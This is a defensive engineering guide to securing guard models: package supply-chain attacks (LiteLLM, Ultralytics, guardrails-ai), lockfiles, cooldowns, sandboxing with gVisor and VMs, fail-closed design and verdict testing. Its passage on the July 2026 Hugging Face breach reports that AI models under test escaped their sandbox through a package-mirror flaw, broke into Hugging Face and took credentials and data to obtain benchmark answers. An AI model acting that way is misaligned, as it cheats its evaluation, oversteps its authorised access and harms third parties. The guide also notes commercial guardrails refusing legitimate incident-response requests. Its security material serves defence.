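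Users noticed the malware in Ultralytics because their processors were unusually busy. According to Safety's *Critical Supply Chain Attack Targets Ultralytics AI Library*, the maintainers released a fix the next day, but the attackers still had access to the build system, so the fix contained the same malware. A clean version followed later that day, but two more malicious versions appeared on December 7.

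### LiteLLM and the security scanner

LiteLLM is a package that gives programs a single interface to language models from many companies. The guardrails-ai package requires it, so a company can have LiteLLM on its guard server without choosing it.

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a scanner developers use to look for security flaws. On March 19, 2026, according to the network company Akamai, a group called TeamPCP used a stolen access token to alter 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's add-on for GitHub's build service. Projects that referred to the add-on by tag, including LiteLLM, then ran the attackers' code, which could steal passwords and tokens from their build systems. Datadog, a monitoring company, traces the same campaign through Checkmarx, another maker of security tools.

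On March 24, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware looked for cloud keys, SSH keys, database passwords and Kubernetes tokens, and sent them to the attackers. FutureSearch, a company that used the package, says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it was the first to report the attack to PyPI. The malware had a bug that kept starting new processes until the machine failed. Trend Micro argues in *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* that the theft might have continued unnoticed without this bug.

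LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which PyPI's staff use to block installation of a suspicious project. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, because PyPI runs the index and published the times of the intermediate steps. It is also the safer figure for an operator checking old installation logs.

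PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. LiteLLM is usually installed 15 to 20 million times a week, which works out to 226,000 to 302,000 installs in that time. PyPI concludes that roughly 40–50% of installs took the newest version. There were fewer victims than downloads, since one machine can install a package repeatedly and security companies also download suspicious files.

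LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs, was not affected because its build used pinned versions. Three days later, the attackers published two malicious versions of Telnyx, a package for telephone services. PyPI quarantined them after 3 hours and 42 minutes.

LiteLLM moved to a new release system after the March attack but was compromised again in the autumn. Jensen and Wang report in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the project's own release pipeline published a malicious version to PyPI on October 21. According to its requirements on DepScope, guardrails-ai 0.10.0 accepts only LiteLLM versions below 1.82.6, which excludes all three malicious releases. A toolkit without an upper limit could have installed them.

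### The worm that reached a guardrail toolkit

The maintainers of PyTorch Lightning, a package for training models, announced on April 30, 2026 that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained code that appeared to steal credentials. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) reproduces their advisory, in which they told users to return to 2.6.1. By their last update on May 12, they had not established how the code got in. They did not publish how many times the two versions were downloaded, how long they were online or how the code was discovered.

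A larger campaign, Mini Shai-Hulud, was also under way by then. Its malware was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. The worm stole a developer's credentials and used them to publish infected versions of other packages. heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* dates the campaign's start to April 29, based on research by the security company Socket.

On the evening of May 11, UTC, the attackers published 84 malicious versions of TanStack's 42 packages in about six minutes, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026). Outside researchers noticed within about 20 minutes, according to the project's own account, reported in InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), but the malware had already begun to spread.

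Less than five hours after the TanStack releases, a malicious version of Mistral's Python package appeared on PyPI. On Linux, importing it downloaded and ran a credential stealer. The release was online for about three hours, and Mistral's advisory doesn't give a download count. Mistral (2026) traced the compromise to one developer's device and found no effect on its main infrastructure. The infected JavaScript packages the worm published under Mistral's name did nothing, because they referred to a file that didn't exist.

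Guardrails AI was hit about an hour after Mistral. OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026) says an attacker published version 0.10.1 of `guardrails-ai` on May 11 at about 6 p.m. Pacific time. Security researchers identified it within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), an entry in a public list of malicious packages, attributes the release to the same worm. According to the security company Gurucul, the project's detailed advisory identifies an employee's stolen GitHub token as the entry point. The attacker used it to start automated jobs in several of the company's repositories.

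The toolkit had about 54,000 downloads a week at version 0.10.0, but nobody has published a count for the malicious version. Guardrails AI says its logs show no requests from that version to its own servers and no evidence that user data left through its systems. This doesn't rule out theft from machines that installed the package, since a credential stealer would normally send what it collects to the attacker. The company advised users who installed it to treat the machine as potentially compromised and replace every credential on it. It also cancelled all the access keys for its online services on May 13. NVD's *CVE-2026-45758*, the official US record, lists 0.10.0 and 0.10.2 as clean.

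The attack shows that a company can be exposed through a safety tool even if it never downloads an unfamiliar model. Some victims contained the damage. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the attackers reached the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

### How likely a short attack is to reach a company

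Most of these releases were online for only a few hours, but companies that rebuild servers often and always use the newest packages have many chances to install one.

Suppose that a malicious release is online for three hours and that a company has 40 guard servers. Each rebuilds once a day at a random time, independently of the others, and installs the newest version. The chance that a particular server rebuilds during the three hours is:

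3 / 24 = 12.5%

The chance that a server misses the release is therefore 87.5%, and the chance that at least one of the 40 installs it is:

1 − 0.875^40 ≈ 99.5%

On average, five servers would install it, and one may be enough if that server holds a key to the company's cloud account. The chance that at least one server installs it is about 99% using PyPI's figure of 2 hours and 32 minutes for LiteLLM, but about 68% using LiteLLM's own figure of 40 minutes.

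Building one copy and distributing it to every server changes the odds:

| How the company installs packages | Chance that any server is affected | Average number affected |
|---|---|---|
| 40 separate daily rebuilds | 99.5% | 5 |
| One daily build, copied to all 40 | 12.5% | 5 |
| One weekly build, copied to all 40 | 1.8% | 0.7 |
| Any number of builds from versions fixed before the attack | 0% | 0 |

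A shared daily build makes an incident much less likely, but each one affects all 40 servers, so the average number of affected servers stays the same. The shared build also lets the company test and check the packages in one place. Pinning the package versions helps most, because a rebuild then installs the same versions whenever it runs.

### Lockfiles with hashes

A lockfile lists the exact version and hash of every package in an installation, including indirect dependencies. If the installer checks the hashes, it refuses any file whose hash doesn't match. Tools such as uv, pip-compile and pipenv can create lockfiles. PyPI warns that `pip freeze` is not enough, because it records versions but no hashes.

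The hashes matter because one release can include separate files for different operating systems and Python versions. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen upload token could add a new file to a release that was years old. pip might then choose that file even for a user who had pinned the version.

PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) describes a limit that closes most of this gap by blocking new files on releases more than 14 days old. PyPI knew of no attack that had used the gap. Some projects had added files late to support new versions of Python, but only 56 of the 15,000 most popular had done so for Python 3.14 after more than 14 days. PyPI tells users not to rely on the limit yet, and an attacker can still add a file during the first 14 days. A hash protects against files added before or after that point.

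The operator should create a guard's lockfile from an installation that has passed its tests. The lockfile needs to include packages that only the bundled code imports. If one is missing, an engineer may later paste the install command from the error message, which bypasses the lockfile. If a package comes from a source branch, as in Qwen's faster setup with SGLang, the operator also has to pin that package to a specific commit.

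A lockfile can also prolong an attack, because if someone updates it while a malicious release is online, every later build will install that release for as long as a copy remains available. Mistral therefore told users to search their lockfiles as well as their servers for the malicious version. A company that uses a lockfile still needs a safe way to decide when to update it.

### Waiting before installing a new release

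With a waiting period, the installer ignores any release younger than a set age, which gives researchers time to find malware before it is installed. pip has supported this since version 26.0, released on January 30, 2026 (*What's new in pip 26.0*, 2026). That version required a fixed cutoff date, but since 26.1 users can set a number of days instead. uv has a similar option.

GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days by default before it proposes a new version. GitHub announced the change on July 14 in *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). In *The case for a cooldown*, GitHub bases the choice on 21 widely reported attacks between 2018 and 2026 and says a short wait could have blocked most of the malicious releases. William Woodruff, a security engineer, had earlier examined ten attacks and found that eight lasted less than a week, according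 to *Package managers need to cool down* (2026).

A three-day wait would have protected users from most of the PyPI attacks described here:

| Package | Time online | Would a three-day wait have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | Up to about five days | Only for the first three days |
| Ultralytics | More than 12 hours, over four versions | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
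| Telnyx | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes |
| Mistral | About 3 hours | Yes |
| guardrails-ai | Found within about 2 hours | Yes |

A seven-day wait before installing new releases would also have protected against the torchtriton attack, and it has little downside if the guard already works. But some attacks go undetected for longer than a week. *Defense in Depth*, a guide to Python security, describes one that stole cloud credentials for about ten days before anyone detected it.

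*On dependency cooldowns* (2025) objects that these historical figures don't show what would happen if everyone waited. Attacks may have been short because early users installed the packages and noticed something wrong. If those users wait a week, malware might go undetected for a week longer.

The LiteLLM case supports this objection, because the attack was discovered when a user's machine crashed. The TanStack and guardrails-ai cases are evidence against it, because security researchers found those releases. Researchers have no reason to wait, and PyPI works with several groups that scan new uploads. Waiting probably becomes somewhat less effective as more companies do it, but one company's decision to wait barely affects how quickly others find malware.

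An attacker can also hide code that stays inactive until the waiting period is over. GitHub acknowledges that its default does little against such code, against sabotage by a maintainer, or against a compromised build system. Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* points out that waiting doesn't remove accidental flaws either. A flawed release can be months old before anyone notices the problem.

### When a security fix can't wait

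Waiting to install a new release is a bad idea if it fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. Dependabot therefore proposes security updates immediately. According to PyPI, Renovate, another update tool, also exempts them from the waiting period by default.

These exemptions depend on someone labelling the release as a security fix. The kernel fix in Transformers 5.3.0 had no public advisory for 81 days, so an update tool would have treated that release like any other. Even so, a three-day wait would have reduced an operator's protection much less than the missing advisory did.

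A fix is more urgent if an attacker can reach the flaw. A company that runs one pinned guard and loads nothing else can usually wait a few days to fix a flaw that only a hostile repository can exploit. It has much less time if customers' messages or requests from the internet can trigger the flaw.

AI has shortened the time users have to upgrade after a patch is published. LiteLLM warns that AI agents can use a public patch to work out an attack before users have upgraded. It plans to give organisations fixes for the most severe flaws through a private registry before releasing them publicly. This would help those with access, but would leave everyone else exposed for longer if attackers already knew of the flaw.

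The false fix for Ultralytics is a reason not to install every urgent release without checking it. A reasonable exception to the waiting period has these steps:

1. Confirm on the project's own website or in a public advisory that the release fixes a flaw the guard server actually has.
2. Lift the waiting period for that exact version only.
3. Compare the old and new lockfiles. If the update also brings in new versions of other packages, keep those at the old version where possible.
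4. Install the new version on an isolated machine without credentials, and test the guard there.
5. Put the new hashes in the lockfile and distribute the tested build.

The third step is easy to miss. When an engineer sets pip's waiting period to zero for one command to install a fix, pip can also accept brand-new releases of every indirect dependency that the command updates. One of those releases could be malicious even if the fix is genuine.

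For an urgent flaw, all this should take hours. If the company can't finish the tests in time, it may be able to turn off the affected feature or block the traffic that reaches it. Taking the guard offline is safe only if the chatbot fails closed, meaning it stops answering while the guard is down.

### A private mirror

A private mirror is a company server that stores copies of packages and supplies them to the company's other machines. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, on mozilla.ai's blog, recommends combining one with a list of permitted packages. If an engineer then mistypes a package name, or pastes an install command from a model card, the install fails with an error when the package isn't on the list.

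The mirror also keeps a guard available when PyPI quarantines its package. During the attack on guardrails-ai, PyPI quarantined the whole project, so even the clean version 0.10.0 was unavailable there, and the maintainers told users to install it from GitHub. If a company had rebuilt its servers from PyPI that night, its guard could have failed to start. With a mirror, the company could have kept using its stored copy of 0.10.0.

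Companies should configure the mirror as the only source of packages. If pip can also search PyPI, an attacker can upload a public package with the same name as an internal one, as happened with torchtriton. The mirror should apply the waiting period so that engineers don't have to remember it.

A mirror can also keep a malicious release after PyPI has removed it, which is why Mistral asked users to check their mirrors, caches and container images. A company that runs a mirror needs someone to follow security advisories and delete affected versions. Otherwise, its servers can keep installing them.

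### Publisher attestations on PyPI

A PyPI attestation records the provenance of a file on the index. It works with Trusted Publishing, which gives the project's workflow a short-lived token for each release, so the project doesn't need to store a long-lived password that someone could steal.

A missing attestation can reveal that an upload bypassed the normal release process, as it did with the later Ultralytics versions. But the attestations on the first versions were valid, because the project's real workflow had published the infected files. Socket reports that Woodruff pointed this out after Ultralytics' founder, Glenn Jocher, initially said that the attackers had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing.

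A valid attestation does not guarantee that a release is safe, as the TanStack attack showed. A missing attestation is more useful as a warning, but only if the project normally provides one. LiteLLM and Telnyx adopted Trusted Publishing after the attacks in March, so users had no earlier attestations to compare with the malicious uploads.

Comparing the package with its public source code might have worked better in LiteLLM's case, because the malicious code was in the files on PyPI but not in the project's GitHub repository. An operator can make this comparison for a few critical packages, such as the guard toolkit itself. Doing it for all 44 packages in PIGuard's list would take far more time, especially since some contain compiled code.

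For most operators, attestations are worth checking when they update the lockfile. If a new version of a package that has always come from one workflow has no attestation, or has one from a different repository, the operator should keep the old version and ask the maintainers why.

### Installing nothing on running servers

A guard server should not download packages when it starts. Some companies put an install command in the start-up script, which is convenient during development. In production, every restart and every extra server added for busy periods can then install new code at an unplanned time.

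A company can instead install the packages once, from the lockfile and the mirror, while building a container image. It tests that image and gives every server the same one. Servers that only run finished images don't need pip or access to a package index. The build still has to use pinned versions, because an unpinned install can put malware into the image. After the LiteLLM attack, the maintainers warned users who had built an image on March 24 with an unpinned install command.

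Guard toolkits can make packages harder to control. guardrails-ai lists pip among its requirements, probably because users can add checks as separate packages. The operator should install any such checks during the build and include them in the lockfile. The operator can then find any remaining downloads by starting the finished image on a test machine without internet access. If the guard tries to download a package, it will fail there instead of in production.

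## Running the guard model in isolation

Even a tested image built from pinned packages can contain hostile code that nobody noticed. The environment where that code runs affects what it can do. A guard only receives text and returns a label, so an operator can remove most of its access to files, networks and credentials without interfering with its work.

### A service that receives text and returns a label

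The simplest way to run Qwen's streaming guard is to load it inside the chatbot's own program. The bundled code can then read everything that program can, including its database login and the passwords for its tools. It is safer to run the guard as a separate service on the internal network:

1. A download job fetches the pinned files, checks their hashes and any signature, and stores them in a folder. It has internet access but never loads the model.
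2. The guard service loads the model from that folder. It runs Qwen's code but has no internet access.
3. The chatbot opens a connection to the guard and sends the text.
4. The guard returns a label and a category over the same connection.
5. The chatbot checks that the answer is one of the expected values and treats anything else as a failure.

The chatbot opens the connection, so the guard never needs to start one, and a firewall can block any connection it tries to start. The rule should cover other company servers and name lookups as well as the web. The check in step 5 protects the chatbot from a compromised guard, which could return a malformed answer to exploit a flaw in the software that reads it. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* documentation, which describes a service that isolates untrusted containers, warns that anything the isolated code can reach needs its own protection.

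| Restriction on the guard | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Separate service | Reading the chatbot's memory, passwords and tools | Reading every message sent for screening |
| No outbound connections | Sending conversations out, or fetching more code | Misusing the answer to the chatbot |
| No cloud or hub credentials | Moving into the company's other accounts | Reading passwords that customers type into messages |
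| Read-only files | Changing the weights or code for later restarts | Changes in memory until the next restart |
| Unprivileged account | Changing system settings or other users' files | Attacks on flaws in the operating system or GPU driver |
| Limits on memory, processor time and processes | Starving other programs on the machine | Slowing or stopping the guard itself |

Under these restrictions, the known credential stealers would have found no cloud keys and had no way to send out what they did collect. The process limit would also have contained the LiteLLM malware's runaway processes.

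Even after password files are deleted, a guard model may still be able to get credentials from the cloud server it runs on. These servers usually have an internal metadata address where a program can request details about the machine and sometimes temporary keys. Google Cloud recommends blocking this address for isolated programs. The guard also doesn't need a hub token, because the download job has already fetched the files.

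Read-only files can cause a problem at start-up because Transformers copies bundled code into a cache before running it. The operator can give the guard a small temporary folder for this cache and have the system empty it at every restart.

The restrictions apply only while the service is running. *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor* (Perot, 2023), an example from the sandboxing program's developers, notes that the commands that build the container image run outside the sandbox. Packages can run code during installation, so the build also needs an isolated machine with no production credentials.

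### The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face

The best-documented recent example of a poorly isolated worker comes from Hugging Face. The worker processed datasets and didn't run a guard model, but like a worker that does, it handled files from strangers and had software that could run code from those files.

According to Hugging Face's disclosure of July 16, a malicious dataset ran code on the worker by exploiting a loader that accepted remote code and a flaw in how the software handled a dataset's configuration. The intruder then gained control of the server running the worker, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters.

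Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later, more detailed timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and 13. The timeline describes the first weakness differently, as a flaw that made the worker return the contents of its own files, including the passwords and access tokens in its environment. The intruder could therefore obtain secrets before running any code. If the worker had held no secrets, this flaw would have revealed much less.

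The intruder also sent the output of its commands out through Hugging Face's API and through datasets it controlled. A firewall rule that allowed traffic only to Hugging Face would not have stopped this. A guard server that is allowed to contact the hub for model updates could leak data the same way, which is a good reason to leave downloads to a separate job.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills on the ExploitGym benchmark, with their usual refusals reduced. The models worked out that Hugging Face might have the benchmark's solutions and broke in to get them.

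OpenAI's test environment was a sandbox with no direct internet access. Its only permitted outside connection was to an internal server that fetched and stored software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to reach the internet. A private package mirror is useful while a company builds a guard's image, but it could give running guards a similar route out if they can reach it. The running service should therefore have no connection to the mirror.

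Hugging Face found no tampering with public models and verified that its container images and published packages were clean. According to the later timeline, the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets apparently related to the benchmark. Hugging Face closed the two routes, rebuilt the affected nodes, replaced credentials and tightened the rules for what may run on its clusters.

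Chizhik (2026) concludes in *Hugging Face Hacked* that systems that process outside data need the same controls as servers that build software, since both run code that others can influence. The breach is little evidence of how often attackers target guard models, and few attackers have been as persistent as the models behind it. But once inside, the intruder relied on three ordinary weaknesses that an operator can remove from a guard server: secrets on a worker, a route from the worker to its node, and credentials on the node that also worked elsewhere.

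### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

The restrictions work only if the guard can't break out of the environment that enforces them. Operators have three common options, which differ mainly in how they handle the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs get files, memory and network connections from the kernel through requests called system calls.

In a plain container, the guard uses the host machine's kernel directly. The kernel isolates the container's files and processes, but a kernel flaw can let hostile code reach the whole machine. gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the guard and the host. This second kernel handles most system calls itself, so the guard has much less contact with the host's kernel. A lightweight virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and the processor helps separate it from the host. Kata Containers and Firecracker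 are tools for running such machines.

| Option | Isolation | GPU use | Documented cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain container | Shares the host's kernel | Through NVIDIA's Container Toolkit | The baseline |
| gVisor | Has its own kernel for most requests, but relies on the host's GPU driver | Selected NVIDIA GPUs and driver versions | Slower system calls, with no added cost for calculations |
| Lightweight virtual machine | Has its own kernel and hardware-backed separation | A whole GPU assigned to the machine | Extra start-up time and memory, and somewhat lower speed |

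*Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates Kata's isolation as stronger than gVisor's, because the host still handles some of gVisor's system calls, but notes that Kata runs more slowly than a Docker container. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a sandbox for AI agents that uses Firecracker because it starts in the low hundreds of milliseconds and lets the host decide exactly which channels the program inside can use. A guard runs for days, so a fast start matters less than control over channels. Firecracker emulates only a few devices, so an operator who needs a GPU should first check whether it supports one.

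#### Escapes through the GPU software

A GPU makes isolation harder because the guard has to communicate with the GPU's driver, which is complex and highly privileged. In a plain container, NVIDIA's Container Toolkit sets up that connection from the host. NVIDIA's *Security Considerations* explains that when a cluster installs the toolkit automatically, the toolkit's container needs privileged access to the host's files and devices. A flaw in the toolkit can therefore let the guard bypass its restrictions.

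Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes such a flaw, CVE-2025-23266, which the security company demonstrated at a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025. A malicious container image could take full control of the host as the container started. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10 and affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, although versions before 1.17.5 were vulnerable only in one mode. NVIDIA published a fix on July 15, 2025. Three days later, the US agency CISA knew of no exploitation, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*.

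The danger was greatest for cloud services that run customers' containers on shared machines. A company that built its own image and added only a guard's model files was less exposed, because the attack had to be part of the image, and code bundled with model files normally runs after the container has started. Companies that downloaded a ready-made image containing a guard didn't have this protection. Blocking internet access to the server wouldn't have stopped the attack, which arrived with the image.

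Wiz had disclosed a similar escape in the toolkit in 2024, and another flaw followed in 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes a gap between when the toolkit checks something and when it uses it, which could let an attacker run code and gain privileges. Version 1.19.1 fixes the flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), an entry from the Spanish cybersecurity institute, lists a publication date of July 1 and a severity score of 8.5. An operator who updated the toolkit after the 2025 flaw and then pinned that version would have to update again.

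Wiz recommends adding at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation, rather than relying on containers alone. Google Cloud says that for GPU work, its gVisor service still protects against flaws in the Linux kernel but not against every flaw in NVIDIA's driver. It also advises against time-sharing one GPU between sandboxes, because the GPU doesn't fully separate them. Perot's set-up also installed the Container Toolkit, so operators who use gVisor this way need the toolkit's security fixes too.

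The host can assign an entire GPU to a virtual machine. NVIDIA documents a component that does this for Kata by attaching the GPU to a pass-through driver. The normal NVIDIA driver then runs inside the virtual machine with the guard. If hostile code exploits that driver, it gains control of the virtual machine's kernel but still has to escape the virtual machine to reach the host. No other program can use the GPU while it is assigned this way.

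A company that rents cloud servers may get most of this benefit more simply. A rented server is usually a virtual machine, so the company can reserve one for the guard and run a plain container on it. Code that escapes the container would control only a server with no other programs, no credentials and no outbound connections. The firewall that blocks those connections has to run outside the server, or the escaped code could switch it off.

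PIGuard and Llama Prompt Guard 2 are small enough to run on a CPU if traffic is moderate. The server then doesn't need the NVIDIA driver or the toolkit, and gVisor can isolate the guard without the exceptions that GPU work requires. Qwen's four-billion-parameter streaming guard would probably be too slow without a GPU.

### How much time isolation adds

Every message has to wait for the guard, so a slow sandbox would delay the chatbot's replies. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports that this sandbox adds no overhead to calculations or to reading memory that is already set up. The overhead comes from system calls, network traffic and some file operations, and it is largest for programs that do little work per request. A guard does a lot of calculation for each short message, so it suits gVisor well.

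*Running gVisor in Production at Scale in Ant* (Tan and He, 2021), published by gVisor, reports how long system calls took at the payment company Ant Group. A very simple call took 62 nanoseconds on ordinary Linux, 236 on Linux with an extra protection against a processor flaw, and 830 under gVisor with hardware support. In gVisor's slowest mode, which its developers no longer recommend for most uses, the call took 6,249 nanoseconds.

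Suppose that a guard makes 1,000 system calls for each verdict. With hardware support, gVisor would add:

1,000 × (830 − 62) nanoseconds ≈ 0.8 milliseconds

A customer wouldn't notice this delay, which would be about 6 milliseconds in the slowest mode. The number of calls is an assumption, and the measurements come from an old processor, but the estimate would have to be 100 times too low before the delay mattered for a single message.

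According to Perot, GPU work adds little to gVisor's total overhead because most communication with the GPU goes through shared memory, where gVisor adds none. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* claims near-native GPU performance but gives no figure. An operator should measure the chosen guard's performance with and without the sandbox, using real message lengths.

The distance between the chatbot and a streaming guard can add more delay than the sandbox does. If the chatbot sends each token to the guard separately, a 300-token reply needs 300 round trips. At 1 millisecond each, they add 0.3 seconds in total, but at 20 milliseconds they add 6 seconds. The guard should therefore run in the same data centre as the chatbot. Sending ten tokens at a time would cut the 6 seconds to 0.6, but the chatbot would have to hold back each group until the guard had checked it.

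Confidential computing, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the host's owner can't read it, has shown much larger overheads in tests. *EnclaveX* (2026) found an overhead of 35.0% to 62.8% in tokens per second compared with an ordinary virtual machine when running an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on an NVIDIA H200 GPU. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues repeatedly swapped models in and out of an H100 GPU and got 45–70% more throughput with the confidential mode off. They attribute the difference mainly to encryption during model loading, which would rarely slow a guard that stays in memory.

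These figures don't measure the overhead of ordinary virtualisation, because both tests compared one virtual machine with another. Confidential computing protects the guard and its data from the host, whereas the operator here wants to protect the host from the guard. A company that screens medical conversations on rented hardware might want both protections, but containing untrusted code doesn't require encryption.

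### Hosting providers that limit bundled code

A company can also leave the isolation to a hosting provider, but some providers refuse to run code from unfamiliar publishers. The cloud company Exoscale permits bundled code on its Dedicated Inference service only for accounts listed in its *Trusted model providers*. The list has 19 Hugging Face accounts, including `qwen`, `nvidia`, `ibm-granite` and `meta-llama`. Customers can ask Exoscale to review another publisher, but it doesn't guarantee approval.

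This rule would have blocked the fake Qwen2 models, since `MENXIANGYU` isn't on the list. It would also block some legitimate guards, including PIGuard and RavenGuard, until their publishers passed a review. It also affects NVIDIA's jailbreak detector, because `nvidia` is on the list but Snowflake is not. Publishers of guards that load without bundled code don't need to be listed.

A guard from an approved publisher may still not work. Exoscale warns that some models need extra packages or special processing that its service doesn't offer. Qwen's streaming guard may be one of them, since it needs either a special function in its bundled code or a modified version of SGLang.

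Exoscale's list of approved accounts, like a verified badge, does not protect against a stolen login. Exoscale does not approve particular versions of an account's code, so customers still need to pin and review the version themselves.

A company can apply a stricter version of the same rule on its own servers. Instead of whole accounts, its list could contain the exact commits that engineers have reviewed, including those in any second repository that supplies code. The software that starts guards would then refuse any commit not on the list.

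If the company moves the guard to a provider, hostile code would run on the provider's machines, away from the company's internal network, but it would still receive every conversation. The company should ask whether the provider keeps copies of the conversations and can block outbound connections from the guard.

### Why a sandbox can't make the verdict honest

Isolation doesn't change how the guard computes its answer, so hostile code or altered weights could still label harmful messages "safe" even inside the strictest virtual machine. The sandbox's logs would show nothing unusual, so finding false verdicts requires testing the guard on messages whose correct labels are already known.

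gVisor's developers make a related point about databases. A sandbox may do little for a trusted database, they note, because the users' data is already inside and an attacker has no need to break out. A guard differs in one useful respect: an intruder who wants to steal conversations still has to get them out, and the firewall can prevent that. An intruder who wants a harmful message to pass only has to return the wrong label, which the layout has to let through.

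The company can still reduce the harm from a false "safe" verdict. If the chatbot can issue refunds, for example, the payment system should enforce its own limit whatever the guard decides. Similarly, the customer database should check which customer is asking and not rely on the guard to stop requests for someone else's data.

### When no verdict arrives

Isolation adds ways for the guard to fail. A memory limit can stop it, a firewall mistake can cut it off from the chatbot, and a failed signature check can keep it from starting. If the guard is unavailable, the chatbot has to either withhold its answer (fail closed) or reply without screening (fail open).

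The choice can look easy if failures are random. Suppose that a chatbot receives 100,000 messages a day, that the guard is available 99.9% of the time, and that it would normally block one message in 200:

Messages without a verdict = 100,000 × 0.001 = 100 a day

Harmful messages among them = 100 / 200 = 0.5 a day

Failing open would let through one harmful message every two days, while failing closed would block about 100 messages a day, nearly all of them harmless. Based on these numbers alone, a manager might reasonably choose to fail open.

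But the calculation holds only if failures are unrelated to what customers write. If someone discovers a message that crashes or stalls the guard, failing open lets them use the chatbot unscreened whenever they want. A public chatbot should therefore fail closed, especially if it can use tools or see private data.

Failing closed means that anyone who can stop the guard can also stop the chatbot. A second copy of the guard helps with random faults. If each copy is unavailable 0.1% of the time and the faults are independent, both are down for about one message in a million, or one every ten days at this company. The second copy doesn't help against a message that crashes both, so the chatbot should refuse such a message after one retry. Limits on message length and on requests per customer make it harder to overload the guard.

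The company also needs to choose the time limit for a verdict carefully. If 99% of verdicts arrive within 200 milliseconds and the company sets the limit there, the chatbot will treat the remaining 1% as failures. That is 1,000 failures a day, ten times as many as the outages cause. A limit of a second or two would avoid most of these refusals, though users would occasionally notice a wait.

Refusals can harm people with urgent, legitimate requests. When Hugging Face's staff investigated the July breach, they first sent the attack records to commercial AI models, whose safety guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff had to switch to an open-weight model on their own servers. The commercial models' guardrails were working as designed, but people who need an answer during a guard outage face the same problem. Hugging Face advised having an alternative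 ready before an incident.

For a customer-service chatbot, the alternative could be a fixed message with a link to a human agent. A simpler guard could also take over temporarily, preferably one without bundled code and from a different publisher, so that one bad update doesn't stop both. The company should test the replacement's accuracy in advance, because using a weak substitute is close to failing open.

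Failing open can be acceptable for an internal tool that answers staff questions from public documents and has no access to private data. The company can store the unscreened conversations and run them through the guard once it works again, which is too late to prevent harm but can show whether anyone took advantage of the outage.

Failing closed is harder when replies are streamed, because the customer may already have read part of the reply when the guard stops working. The chatbot should end the reply at the last token that passed and explain that it can't continue. If even a few unscreened words would be unacceptable, the company should hold back the whole reply until the guard has checked it.

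Engineers can find out how their chatbot behaves when the guard fails by switching the guard off in a test environment and sending the chatbot a few messages. They should also make the guard respond too slowly and return an unreadable answer, since the software may handle each case in different code. A general error handler meant to keep the chatbot running can easily let it reply without a verdict from the guard.

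## Testing the verdicts and responding to a compromise

A guard that answers on time and in the right format but gives the wrong label is much harder to notice than one that stops answering. The operator can look for this fault by sending the guard messages whose correct labels are known, comparing its verdicts with those of a second guard, and tracking how often it blocks messages.

### A fixed set of test inputs

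The test set starts with harmful messages that the reviewed version of the guard labels "unsafe". The operator stores the label and score for each message, then repeats the test each time the guard starts or is updated, before it receives real traffic.

Suppose that someone has altered the guard so that it now labels a random 1% of harmful messages "safe". Each test input still has a 99% chance of getting its usual label. The chance that at least one of 300 inputs exposes the change is:

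1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Smaller changes need larger test sets:

| Share of harmful messages that the altered guard passes | Test inputs needed for a 95% chance of noticing |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

At 20 verdicts a second, 300 inputs take 15 seconds, and even the largest of these sets takes only two and a half minutes.

Testing with new inputs improves the chance of detecting an altered model, but repeating the same inputs doesn't, because an altered model usually gives the same answer to the same message. With four different batches of 300 inputs, the chance of missing a change that affects a random 1% of messages falls to about six in a million.

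Tampering may also affect only one kind of message. If a guard starts passing half of all requests for weapons advice, one input on that subject has a 50% chance of revealing the change, and ten have a 99.9% chance. The test set therefore needs about ten inputs for each category and language that matters to the company. It also needs harmless messages, to reveal wrong blocks, and prompts that are each tested once with a safe reply and once with an unsafe one. HaloGuard 2.0's developers found their accidental fault using such pairs.

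The inputs should reach the guard by the same route and in the same batch sizes as customers' messages. Otherwise, the test could miss a fault like RavenGuard's, which appears only in batches, and hostile bundled code might be able to tell tests from real traffic.

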